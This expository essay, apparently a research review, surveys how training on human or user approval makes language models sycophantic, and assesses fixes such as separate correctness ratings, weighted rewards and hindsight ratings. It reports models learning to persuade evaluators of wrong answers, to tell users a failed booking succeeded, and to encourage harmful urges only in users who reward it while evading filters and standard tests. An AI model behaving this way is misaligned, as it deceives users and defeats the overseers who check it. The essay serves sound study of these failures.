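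Unlike best-of-N selection, reinforcement learning changes the model itself. Bhattacharjee and colleagues followed a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, through 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning in which an AI judge, rather than human raters, scored answers against written criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. Some of the criteria called for sycophancy, although nobody had asked for it when generating them. Under the criteria for social harmony, for example, the judge had to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

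For each of 20 values, the team trained one model on criteria that emphasised the value and another on criteria that favoured its opposite. The gap between their rates of inappropriate agreement grew from 0.34 percentage points after 10 steps to 1.07 after 250, 1.66 after 500 and 2.95 after 1,000. By the end, the models trained to emphasise the values agreed inappropriately on 39.9% of test prompts, compared with 36.9% for those trained to favour the opposites and 37.9% for a model trained with a neutral judge.

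This matches the prediction that a bias in the reward has more effect as training continues, though the final difference is modest. The team had picked values likely to make the judge favour sycophancy. For 20 values picked at random, the differences went in both directions. We also can't tell from this experiment how much a model would learn from human labels.

### Do raters get worse at spotting errors?

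Models can earn approval in other ways than agreeing with the user. If raters can't check an answer, training may favour whatever looks right. Wen and colleagues tested this with human evaluators, using questions about long stories from the QuALITY dataset and programming problems from the APPS dataset. No user stated a belief in these tasks, so the results concern the false approval rate, not the reward gap.

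In the reading task, a 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it against two reward models in turn, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on general Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests available. Evaluators in a pilot study had checked programs in much the same way, by writing two or three simple tests each.

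Afterwards, 35 experienced readers and 10 students with Python experience judged answers from before and after RLHF, without knowing which were which. They earned more when they judged correctly.

| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF | Rise (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, verdicts on similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 |
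| QuALITY, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 |
| APPS, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 |

Wen and colleagues report the first and last of these rises as "24.1%" and "18.3%", but these figures are percentage points. In both cases, evaluators became about 1.6 times as likely to accept a wrong answer.

The share of answers that were actually correct barely changed, while the share that evaluators judged correct rose by 6.0 to 14.3 points. Someone who saw only their judgments would have concluded that the model was improving.

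The evaluators' overall error rate rose in all three set-ups, for example from 31.3% to 45.7% on programs. They had not simply become more generous, since that would have made them accept more right answers too, which might have offset the extra mistakes. They worked about as hard as before, using the full three minutes on each reading question and slightly more time on each program.

The evaluators' comments suggest how the answers persuaded them. Before RLHF, the model's arguments for wrong answers were often irrelevant or contradictory. Afterwards, they were more consistent and included more convincing fabrications. One contained an invented quotation full of economic statistics, which the evaluator cited as proof that the answer was right. Programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own simple tests. In one case, the program written after RLHF passed every test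 the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The program written before RLHF passed 58.3% of the full set, but its clearer layout made the mistake easy to find.

### The dispute over the missing story

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that much of this may come from faults in the experiment. They question whether Wen and colleagues showed models learning to mislead under normal RLHF, though they don't dispute that optimising for human feedback gives a model an incentive to do so.

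Chandna and colleagues inspected the code for the reading task and found that the reward model was not given the story. It received only the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument, so it could not tell whether a quotation was real. The model in training received only the first 482 tokens of stories that averaged about 5,000. When they asked GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened versions, it judged that 86–89% of the shortened ones lacked the information needed to answer the question. The model could therefore always learn to sound right, even though it could rarely learn to answer correctly. When they repeated the training, their models gave the same letter, whether A or B, about 98% of the time.

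They then repaired the version that used Chatbot Arena votes. They gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, rewrote the prompts and had the model reason before choosing an answer. Accuracy rose above 70% during training, whereas in the original set-up it had stayed around 50%, the rate expected from guessing.

The critics also ran an ablation, a test that removes one change to isolate its effect. They kept the newer model and the new prompts but shortened the stories again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the full text accounts for most of the improvement. But the reward hacking had also disappeared, so the missing text can't fully explain the original result. The change of model or the new prompts must also have mattered, and nobody has tested those separately. Chandna and colleagues think the original finding is fragile in either case.

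The critics counted reward hacking as a rise in reward together with a fall in accuracy, but Wen and colleagues' main finding was that evaluators accepted more wrong answers while accuracy barely changed. A model could therefore show no reward hacking by the critics' measure and still become more persuasive when wrong. Testing for this requires showing its answers to people, and the critics did not rerun the human study.

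Wen and colleagues replied to the critics that they had deliberately built flaws into the reward to study the effects of flawed supervision, and that they never instructed the model to deceive or directly rewarded deception. They argued that judges with little time can't check a long text, so hiding the story from the reward model imitates a real weakness. They added that popular training software often shortens texts and that many companies can't afford to train on long ones. The critics answered that the paper doesn't mention these choices, and that judges in the earlier studies it drew on had other help, such as a tool for verifying quotations.

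The two sides disagree less than the argument suggests. Wen and colleagues themselves trained a model on the true answers, and found that accuracy improved while false approval rose much less. Both teams' results suggest that models learn to persuade when the reward can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, which is also a reason to give judges the source text. It is unclear how often ordinary RLHF creates these conditions, so the 24-point rise is a poor estimate of the effect of commercial training.

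The programming result is less vulnerable. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which might have encouraged denser code. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun this experiment, but they say they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect.

### User clicks as a reward

Commercial developers can also train on free feedback from their millions of users. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on 27 April and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

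The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks and changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

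That makes the clicks a likely cause but not a proven one. OpenAI hasn't published a comparison of the same update with and without them.

OpenAI explained more clearly why nobody stopped the release. The new model did well in the company's standard evaluations and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and gave more weight to the users' favourable reactions. The trial relied partly on the same kind of clicks as the new reward. If users click thumbs-up for agreeable answers, a more agreeable model will score well on both the reward and the trial, so the trial can't serve as an independent check.

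In a more controlled test published by Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*) trained a reward model to predict when users of the Meta AI chatbot would react to a message with a heart. They combined this reward with separate ones for helpfulness and safety, and trained three versions of a model, varying only the weight on predicted hearts. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

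| Weight on hearts | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase took hearts from about 0.10% of messages to 0.13%. The helpfulness score comes from a reward model trained on annotators' choices, not from users.

The "bye" column shows that the model had learned to associate goodbyes with hearts. Users tend to leave a heart at the end of a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one. The most heavily trained version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users who were still talking. Both heart-trained versions became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions.

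None of this measures agreement with false claims, but Han and colleagues did find that their reward model was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, even though users left hearts on factual answers they perceived as correct. Training on such a reward does little to encourage a model to correct users, and in their system any such encouragement had to come from the other rewards.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), from a later Meta project, reaches a similar conclusion about thumbs-up clicks. It reports that these clicks also cluster at the end of conversations, among thanks and good wishes, and that users often don't click when the model asks a useful clarifying question. After a failed experiment, the developers stopped using predicted clicks as a direct training reward and kept them only as an additional score for choosing among candidate answers.

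### Learning which users to mislead

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied how bad the results of training on approval could become. For ethical and practical reasons, they used other language models to simulate users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model already trained to behave safely. In each round, the model talked to the simulated users and then learned from the conversations they rated especially well or badly.

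In one task, a user asks the assistant to book a ticket, and the booking system returns an error that the user can't see. Simulated users gave poor ratings when the assistant admitted the error. Over several rounds, the assistant learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of the trip. The false answer worked because users rated it before they could discover that it was false, not because they were unusually gullible or fond of flattery.

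In another task, users tell the assistant about a harmful urge, such as returning to drug use. The researchers had some users, called "gameable", reward encouragement and the rest reward sound advice. Even when only 2% were gameable, the model learned to encourage those users while treating the others properly. Each conversation came with a description of the user's character, which allowed the model to distinguish the two groups. The effect didn't depend on the descriptions calling anyone gullible.

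The reweighting formula helps explain why such a small group is enough. It applies to each prompt separately, so sensible ratings from 98% of users don't protect the other 2% if the model can recognise that 2%. Williams and colleagues argue that this makes user feedback easier to exploit than annotator feedback. A model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can only exploit weaknesses that annotators share. But annotators who write their own prompts, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did, also reveal something about themselves.

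The experiment shows that a model with safety training can start giving harmful answers within a few rounds if those answers get higher ratings. Versions of Gemma 2, another family of models, with up to 27 billion parameters did the same. The simulations don't measure how many real people would reward such behaviour, since the researchers told the simulated users how to react. The researchers also describe one of their four tasks as unrealistic.

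Two safeguards only partly worked. Mixing standard safety data into the training did little to improve the conversations about harmful urges, even when it made up as much as 75% of the data. Using another language model to filter out harmful conversations before training often helped. In the booking task, though, the filter mainly led the assistant to switch from lying about the ticket to steering users away from booking, which the filter was less likely to catch.

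Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often missed the harmful behaviour. Scores barely changed for many of the harmful models, and the model trained with 2% gameable users scored the same as the original. Adding safety data improved the scores without removing the behaviour. An average reward gap over ordinary prompts could miss it for the same reason: few of those prompts would come from the users the model had learned to treat differently.

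## Is it enough to ask about satisfaction and correctness separately?

The simplest way to separate approval from confirmed correctness is to ask raters separately how satisfied they are with an answer and whether it is right. This should work well for raters who know that antibiotics don't cure flu but pick the kinder answer anyway.

People's stated reasons for liking an assistant vary in a way that a single question would miss. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports an experiment in which 500 people talked briefly with three unlabelled AI systems, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and chose the one they would most like to keep talking to. Most (54.6%) chose the sycophantic system, and they were more likely to say their choice understood them best or was easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging system were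 more likely to mention objective advice. These are reasons for preferring a whole system, though, and they don't show that people can tell which of its claims are true.

### Separate scales, past and present

Developers have used separate scales since the early days of RLHF. OpenAI's contractors ranked InstructGPT's answers and also labelled them for truthfulness. For GopherCite, a 2022 model that backed its answers with quotations, DeepMind asked raters whether an answer was plausible and whether the quotation supported it. For Sparrow, a chat model from the same year, DeepMind collected preferences separately from judgements of whether an answer broke particular rules.

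NVIDIA brought this approach to open datasets. For *HelpSteer* (2023), about 200 annotators scored answers for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) kept the five scales for *HelpSteer2* but had at least three people score each answer. They trained a reward model to predict all five scores, and argue that predicting verbosity separately stops a reward model from rewarding length as if it were quality.

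*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a later NVIDIA dataset, relied on a single overall judgement. It contains about 40,000 comparisons in which annotators said which answer was better and by how much, and explained why in a sentence or two. Annotators needed a relevant degree for science questions and work experience for programming ones, and the guidelines encouraged them to check claims online. They also recorded whether answers contained incorrect information, but NVIDIA did not release those labels.

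In *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) got separate verdicts another way, by using a language model to turn annotators' paragraphs of feedback into yes-or-no judgements such as "accuracy of information: yes". They prefer these to numerical ratings because people disagree about what separates a 3 from a 4. Reward models trained on the extracted verdicts outperformed Bradley–Terry models trained on the same prompts and answers, in two tests that mostly concern correctness. This is a good sign for separate labels, although the tests don't measure how much the models reward agreeing with a user's false claim.

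The procedure has two weak points for our purposes. The team kept a criterion only if all of an answer's annotators had raised something similar, which reduced about 1.2 million judgements to about 100,000. This removes one person's odd opinions but not a misconception that all three share. Annotators also began every piece of feedback by stating how helpful the answer was, so they had committed to an overall verdict before they wrote anything about accuracy.

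*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), which contains conversations with people from many countries, has a similar problem of order. It includes separate sliders for qualities such as factuality, fluency and helpfulness. But according to *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), participants filled them in after the whole conversation, and only for the opening answer they had rated highest. The rejected answers have no factuality score, so nobody can use the sliders to check whether the winner was more factual. *Feedback Forensics* (2025), which measures the traits that preference data encourage, gives PRISM's choices a score of 0.26 for verbosity, 0.13 for factual correctness and 0.10 for confident statements.

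Commercial developers publish much less about their rating forms. OpenAI has described training on several reward signals, including one for correctness. The RLBFF paper notes that recent open models combine human preferences with programs that check answers. That combination also separates approval from correctness, but only on tasks where a program can check the answer.

### The halo effect

Asking about satisfaction and correctness separately doesn't guarantee independent answers. A rater's overall impression can influence their scores for specific qualities, which psychologists call the halo effect. For example, a rater who likes a polished answer may also mark it as correct.

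Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) ran the most direct test of this on language models in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. One group of crowdworkers checked 900 answers for ten kinds of error, while another group scored the same answers for overall quality. The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the quality score. Refusing to answer lowered it most, and factual errors had a much smaller effect. This supports asking about facts separately, since an overall score can easily hide factual errors.

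The separate question about correctness was also unreliable. In some pairs, the researchers swapped in an answer that the same model had written to a different prompt. These answers were irrelevant but should have been no less factual. Raters still reported more factual errors in them, even though the instructions said to judge factuality regardless of the request. Apparently, they had first decided that the answer was bad and then found fault with its facts.

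In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues told models to write in different tones. Crowdworkers marked factual errors, with instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, and the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves. These are the shares of answers in which each group found a factual error, leaving out refusals:

| Tone the model was told to use | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
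|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers reported errors a little more than half as often as the researchers did in cautious answers, but only about a tenth as often in assertive ones. The researchers found the most errors in the assertive answers, where the crowdworkers found the fewest. The researchers' sample of 300 answers included roughly 60 in each of five writing styles, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The researchers also acknowledge that their labels are not strictly unbiased. But the gap for assertive answers is too wide for small samples to explain easily.

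Assertiveness also had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality scores. So assertiveness can raise both scores on a two-question form, and raters may give a confident, agreeable falsehood high marks for both satisfaction and correctness.

In HelpSteer2, helpfulness and correctness ratings have a correlation of 0.943, up from 0.853 in the original HelpSteer. The published averages and spreads imply that the difference between an answer's two scores has a standard deviation of only about 0.43 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The correctness score therefore adds little information beyond the helpfulness score.

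Wang and colleagues explain the correlation more favourably. They argue that nearly all the answers were coherent, so factual accuracy became the main difference between helpful and unhelpful ones. A halo effect would produce the same correlation, and so would overlapping definitions, since NVIDIA's correctness scale also covers completeness and a complete answer is usually helpful. The correlation alone can't distinguish these explanations, though comparing the ratings with verified facts could. A high correlation on everyday prompts is also weak evidence of how the two ratings relate on the less common prompts in which a user states a false belief.

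Later evidence also suggests that people find an assistant more credible when they like it. In the policy discussions that Naveed and Fain set up, participants liked the accuracy-first version of the assistant less than the unmodified one and also trusted it less (an average of 3.73 out of 5, against 4.26). This is only indirect support for a halo effect, because participants rated their trust in the assistant rather than the correctness of a particular claim, and the accuracy-first version may also have sounded colder.

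Asking raters to explain their judgments is unlikely to expose the problem. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), only 5.9% of annotators' written reasons mentioned style, and 1.4% mentioned sycophantic factors. The paper attributes these low rates to its instructions to focus on substance, which may well have helped. But a rater who finds a confident answer more believable will sincerely write that it was more accurate. Language models used as raters have a similar weakness. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), adding a line saying that a famous investor or entrepreneur backed a business model shifted a language model's assessment by 12–13 percentage points.

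The order of the questions also matters. In the study by Hosking and colleagues, people who had just checked an answer for specific errors gave overall scores that followed those errors more closely. A developer who can use only one overall score might improve it by having raters check the facts first. But to measure approval by itself, it would be better to ask people who haven't checked the facts, because checking changes the approval ratings they give.

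### One false sentence in a long answer

A single correctness question is also harder to answer for longer text. Suppose an answer about flu gives sound advice on rest, fluids and fever, then wrongly agrees that leftover antibiotics will help. A rater may mark the whole answer correct because most of its sentences are right.

*Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) looked for this pattern in human verdicts on summaries. A summary is supposed to count as faithful only if the source document supports every sentence in it. Five language models judged each sentence separately, and the researchers tested whether the human verdict on the whole summary was closer to the average of those judgements or to the worst one.

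Human verdicts followed the average more closely for all five models on two of the four datasets, and for three of the five models on the other two. The researchers then reviewed a sample of summaries that people had called faithful but all five models had flagged. They agreed that 61 of the 78 flagged sentences were unsupported. The share of human-approved summaries that all five models flagged ranged from 2% to 40% across the datasets, so the problem seems to depend heavily on the material and how people annotated it.

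These raters had the source document in front of them, and no user's belief was at stake. Raters who must judge a claim from memory would probably miss more.

Asking about smaller pieces of text may help. In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) had annotators correct the wrong parts of image descriptions instead of ranking whole answers. Each original and its corrected version formed a training pair that differed little apart from the errors, so tone and polish had little influence on the preference. Human checkers found errors about objects in 33.6% of the model's answers before training on 1,400 such examples and 21.9% after. The researchers also improved other parts of the training, so the corrections may not explain the whole reduction. When an answer contains an agreeable falsehood, the wrong part is often what pleases the user, so correcting it would still change how much they like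 the answer. But training would favor the corrected version, because the annotator has already decided which version is right.

### Combining the two scores

A developer with two scores still has to turn them into one reward. The usual choice is a weighted sum, which Meta used when it added predicted heart reactions to its other rewards. For satisfaction S and a correctness verdict C, which is 1 if the rater marks the answer correct and 0 otherwise,

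$$\text{reward} = S + wC.$$

Suppose the answer that endorses antibiotics for flu gets a satisfaction score of 5, and the correction gets 3. If raters always recognise the truth, only the correction receives the added weight for correctness, w, so its total is 3 + w and the false answer's total stays at 5. The correction then scores higher whenever w is above 2.

Now suppose that raters confirm the falsehood 60% of the time and the correction 90% of the time. On average, the falsehood earns 5 + 0.6w and the correction earns 3 + 0.9w. The correction comes out ahead only if 0.3w is greater than 2, so the weight must be above about 6.7. In general, if $S_F$ and $S_T$ are the satisfaction scores of the false and true answers, and $c_F$ and $c_T$ are the shares of raters who mark them correct, the condition is

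$$w > \frac{S_F - S_T}{c_T - c_F}, \qquad \text{provided } c_T > c_F.$$

Asking separate questions helps only to the extent that raters confirm true answers more often than false ones. If they confirm both equally often, the denominator is zero and no weight on correctness is large enough. The halo effect worsens both the numerator and the denominator, because making a false answer more pleasing raises satisfaction with it ($S_F$) and probably also the rate at which raters confirm it ($c_F$).

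Another option is a gate, which gives an answer its satisfaction score if the rater marks it correct and zero otherwise. With perfect verdicts, this is stricter than a weighted sum because the falsehood always scores zero. But with the imperfect verdicts above, the falsehood still scores higher on average, at 5 × 0.6 = 3.0 compared with 3 × 0.9 = 2.7 for the correction.

| Falsehood marked correct | Correction marked correct | Weight needed in a sum | Average reward through a gate (falsehood, correction) |
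|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | above 2 | 0, 3.0 |
| 30% | 90% | above 3.3 | 1.5, 2.7 |
| 60% | 90% | above 6.7 | 3.0, 2.7 |
| 80% | 90% | above 20 | 4.0, 2.7 |
| 90% | 90% | no weight works | 4.5, 2.7 |

A false approval rate of 60% is plausible. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, evaluators accepted 65–70% of wrong answers after RLHF.

A gate's result also depends on where the satisfaction scale starts. If the same ratings run from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5, the falsehood scores 2.4 and the correction 1.8, which doubles the falsehood's lead. Adding a fixed bonus for passing the gate shrinks that lead, and on the original scale any bonus above 1 point would put the correction ahead.

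Several raters could judge each answer, but the result would depend on the voting rule. With three raters drawn at random from the same population, a majority would approve the falsehood about 65% of the time and the correction about 97%. The falsehood would still score higher, by 3.2 to 2.9. Adding more raters would widen the gap, because a majority of a large group would approve the falsehood almost every time. Requiring all three raters to approve would reverse the result, to about 1.1 for the falsehood and 2.2 for the correction, but it would also reject 27% of the corrections.

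Developers can also impose a constraint, for example by maximising satisfaction on condition that raters mark at least 75% of answers correct. A model that can give only these two answers would then give the falsehood as often as the constraint allows. That is a quarter of the time with perfect verdicts, and half the time if raters mark the falsehood correct 60% of the time and the true answer 90%. With those imperfect verdicts, a 90% requirement would rule out the falsehood, but no mixture of the two answers could meet a higher one. If the requirement applies to the average over many prompts, the model can also give its false answers to the users who would enjoy them most.

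The fewer errors raters catch, the larger the weight a developer would have to choose. The error counts from Hosking and colleagues give a rough idea of how large. If we generously assume that every error the crowdworkers reported was real, they caught about 57% of the errors in cautious answers, 21% in ordinary ones and 9% in assertive ones. With the same two-point difference in satisfaction, the weight would have to be above 3.5, 9.4 and 22 respectively. These figures are only illustrative, because the answers contained ordinary factual mistakes, not endorsements of a user's belief.

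A large weight also multiplies any mistakes in the verdict. Crowdworkers were 4.9 percentage points less likely to report an error in an assertive answer than in a cautious one. At a weight of 22, that difference would count for more than one point of satisfaction, so training would push the model to sound confident even when it was wrong. Increasing the weight is therefore a poor substitute for more accurate verdicts, which might come from giving raters evidence or choosing and training them more carefully.

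## What changes when raters judge after seeing the outcome?

Another way to get a more accurate verdict is to ask for it later. A shopper who has just heard from an assistant that a cheap television has 8K resolution can only guess whether that's true, but will know after using the television at home. A rating given at that point is a *hindsight rating*. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose training assistants on such ratings, using simulated outcomes to avoid waiting for real ones.

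### Forecasts and results

Liang and colleagues assume that the value of advice depends on the results of acting on it. A rater who judges at the end of a conversation hasn't seen those results, so the rating depends on a prediction based largely on what the assistant has just said. Training can therefore raise the rating by improving the advice or by inflating the rater's expectations.

The paper defines two values that make the difference precise. In slightly simplified notation, let a be the choice that the user makes after the conversation, o a possible outcome, and U(o) how good that outcome is for the user. Then

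$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \sum_o P_{\text{rater}}(o \mid a, \text{conversation})\,U(o), \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \sum_o P_{\text{world}}(o \mid a)\,U(o).$$

The *foresight value* uses the probabilities the rater assigns to outcomes after the conversation. The *hindsight value* uses probabilities that don't depend on what the assistant said, because they come from the world or from a model of the world that isn't given the conversation.

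Suppose the shopper needs 8K, and score a television with it as +1 and one without it as −1. The assistant says that the cheapest set has 8K, which leaves the shopper 95% sure that it does. The foresight value of buying it is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. If the set is really 4K, the hindsight value is −1. A more confident sales pitch could raise the foresight value toward 1, but the hindsight value would stay at −1. Recommending a set that does have 8K would also have a foresight value of 0.90 if the shopper believed it equally, so a shopper who rates immediately can't tell the honest assistant from the dishonest one.

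### Can a simulated outcome replace a real one?

Real outcomes take time, and letting people come to harm to get a label is hard to justify. Liang and colleagues therefore have a language model simulate what happens after the user's choice, and show raters the result before asking for a rating. The simulator must not have access to the conversation.

This condition explains why even an inaccurate simulator can help. Suppose the simulator wrongly gives the 4K television a 30% chance of having 8K. Its estimate of the purchase's value is then 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 instead of −1. The assistant can't increase this error by praising the television, because the simulator's input doesn't include the praise.

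I see two places where the argument could fail.

The assistant still decides what to recommend, so it can exploit any mistake that the simulator makes consistently. If the simulator wrongly predicts that antibiotics shorten flu, recommending them will always produce a good simulated outcome, however the assistant words the advice. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that if an evaluator's mistakes during training follow a learnable pattern, every sufficiently capable model will learn to predict the evaluator's verdict instead of answering honestly. The theorem concerns idealised models, but a popular misconception is a pattern that a model could learn.

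The conversation can also affect the rating directly, because the rater sees it along with the outcome. The rater might still give a charming assistant credit for a mediocre purchase. Liang and colleagues add that a simple simulation may miss consequences that unfold over several stages.

### Shopping, restaurants and courses

Liang and colleagues tested the method on advice about what to buy, where to eat and which online course to take. In each task, the assistant saw three options with their prices and eight features, some marked as unspecified. The user had to ask the assistant which options met a given requirement.

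The researchers scored the user's final choice. Choosing nothing scored 0, and choosing an option that failed the requirement scored −1. If the option met the requirement, its score was the lowest price among the options that met it, divided by the price the user paid. For example, if the requirement is 8K and two televisions have it, at $1,438 and $1,860, buying the cheaper one scores 1 and buying the more expensive one scores 0.77.

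A large language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the user, rated the service and simulated the outcomes. For each task, it compared pairs of conversations, producing 10,000 pairs for training and 1,000 for validation. In the ordinary condition, it compared them right after the conversations. Under "partial hindsight", it was first shown whether the chosen item met the requirement, and under "oracle hindsight", it was first shown the facts about all the options.

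In the shopping task, Llama-2-7B trained by reinforcement learning on immediate ratings reached an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1. Its average utility fell to −0.71, so its simulated customers would have done better to buy nothing. Training with partial hindsight gave an average satisfaction of 0.41 and an average utility of 0.18. In the restaurant and course tasks, immediate ratings also lowered utility, and hindsight raised it.

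The simulator didn't need to be large. When the assistant's own 7-billion-parameter model simulated the outcomes, utility was still 0.12. But all the relevant facts were in a short product table, and outcomes in medicine or personal relationships would be much harder to simulate.

### What 200 shoppers thought afterwards

The researchers then had 200 people each shop with one of two versions of Llama-3-8B, one trained on immediate ratings and the other on partial-hindsight ratings. Participants received a requirement, chose questions from a menu, read the assistant's pre-generated answers and decided whether to buy. They then rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers learned whether the item met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again. Buyers then kept or returned the item, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

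| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The two assistants' first ratings were almost the same, but their second ratings differed by more than a point. The first ratings correlated significantly with utility only for the hindsight-trained assistant. They were therefore informative only when the assistant was fairly honest, and a developer with no other data couldn't have known whether to rely on them.

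These people rated the assistants after training was finished, and none of their ratings were used for training. They also weren't spending their own money, and those who didn't buy anything had no new information when they gave their second rating.

The training labels were simulated, so the results depend heavily on how well the simulated user imitates people. Liang and colleagues checked this on ten shopping scenarios, with 30 people judging each. The simulated user agreed with the majority's preferred store in all ten and matched people's purchasing choices 95% of the time. But with only ten scenarios, a simulated user that agreed with the majority just 75% of the time would still get all ten right about once in 18 attempts. Simulated raters may also have room to improve. Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, trained simulators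 on records of real conversations, and the trained simulators' ratings correlated better with human judgements than those of prompted simulators of the same size.

### Falsehoods that no outcome exposes

The benefit was much smaller on a general sycophancy test from TrustLLM, a set of trustworthiness tests. The test measures how much a model's answers shift when the user states a different preference, and lower scores are better. Llama-3-8B scored 0.685 before the shopping training, 0.700 after training on immediate ratings and 0.667 after training on hindsight ratings. Hindsight training improved on the original model by only 0.018, and the paper gives no margin of error for these scores. The average score for avoiding false or invented information improved more clearly, from 0.44 to 0.50.

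That difference makes sense because shoppers in the training task had a requirement, but no mistaken belief for the assistant to endorse. The assistant learned not to misdescribe products, which is different from learning to tell users they are wrong. The test also counts any shift towards the user's preference, whether or not the new answer is false.

Even in shopping tasks, raters who see the outcome would still miss some falsehoods. In a failure case from the paper, a shopper wants the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models have them, at $950 and $770, but the hindsight-trained assistant says the $950 one is the only suitable option. The shopper buys it, finds the racks adjust and has no reason to complain. A rater would notice the wasted $180 only if they also saw the facts about the other dishwashers, as in oracle hindsight.

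The flu example is harder still because most people recover from flu whatever they take. A user who finishes antibiotics left over from last winter will probably feel better within a week or two and may credit the tablets, so seeing the outcome could make them more confident in the false answer.

Ratings made after the outcome favor a correction over a false answer only if enough users discover the mistake. Suppose, as before, that the false answer gets a satisfaction score of 5 and the correction gets 3, and that users who discover the mistake lower the false answer's score to 1. If a share q of users discover it, the false answer averages 5 − 4q, which is below 3 only if q is more than half. For many beliefs, q will be close to zero because the user never acts on them. For example, someone who thinks the sun looks yellow from space is unlikely to run into a problem that reveals the mistake.

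### Training on events that have already happened

Forecasts can be scored against real outcomes without a rater. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) gave a model news published before a cutoff date and asked it for the probability that an event would happen by a later date. A separate language model read later news and recorded whether the event happened. The first model's reward depended on the probability it had assigned to the actual outcome.

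The researchers avoided waiting for outcomes by using events that had already happened. They hid all news from after the cutoff and chose events too recent to appear in the model's original training data. The resolver never saw the forecasts, so they argue its errors add noise without giving the model something to exploit. As with simulated outcomes, this is safe only if the errors don't follow a pattern the model can learn.

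After training on 5,120 questions, Qwen3-32B's Brier score fell from 0.247 to 0.179 on 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The trained model also beat a version with about seven times as many parameters, which scored 0.211. The trained model's calibration error, the gap between its stated probabilities and how often the events happened, fell by about half.

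Resolved events can produce preference data too. In *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025), researchers had a model write several forecasts for the same question, then ranked them by how close they came to the result. If the event didn't happen, a 5% forecast ranks above a 10% forecast. They trained the model on the ranked pairs, and control models on randomised labels, to separate the effect of the outcomes from that of the extra training material. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports a Brier score of 0.190 for seven combined runs of a model trained on about 100,000 historical questions, most of them synthetic.

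In *Do Your Own Research* (2026), the model also learned to find its own evidence, while filters blocked anything published after the cutoff. After training on more than 2,100 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, it scored 0.254 on a variant of the Brier score, practically tied with Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.256, and cost about 5% as much to run.

These results show that training a model on facts that emerge later can make it more accurate. They are weaker evidence about falsehoods that please the user, because the forecasting tasks involve no user whose beliefs the model could flatter. A user's own plans are also harder to grade than public events.

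### Which answer deserves the credit?

For each forecasting question, Turtel and colleagues had the model produce four forecasts and reinforced those that scored above the group's average. They could grade all four against the same result because the forecasts don't affect the event. Advice does affect what happens, so the outcome of following one answer doesn't show what would have happened after another. A simulator can show this by replaying the same situation with a different choice.

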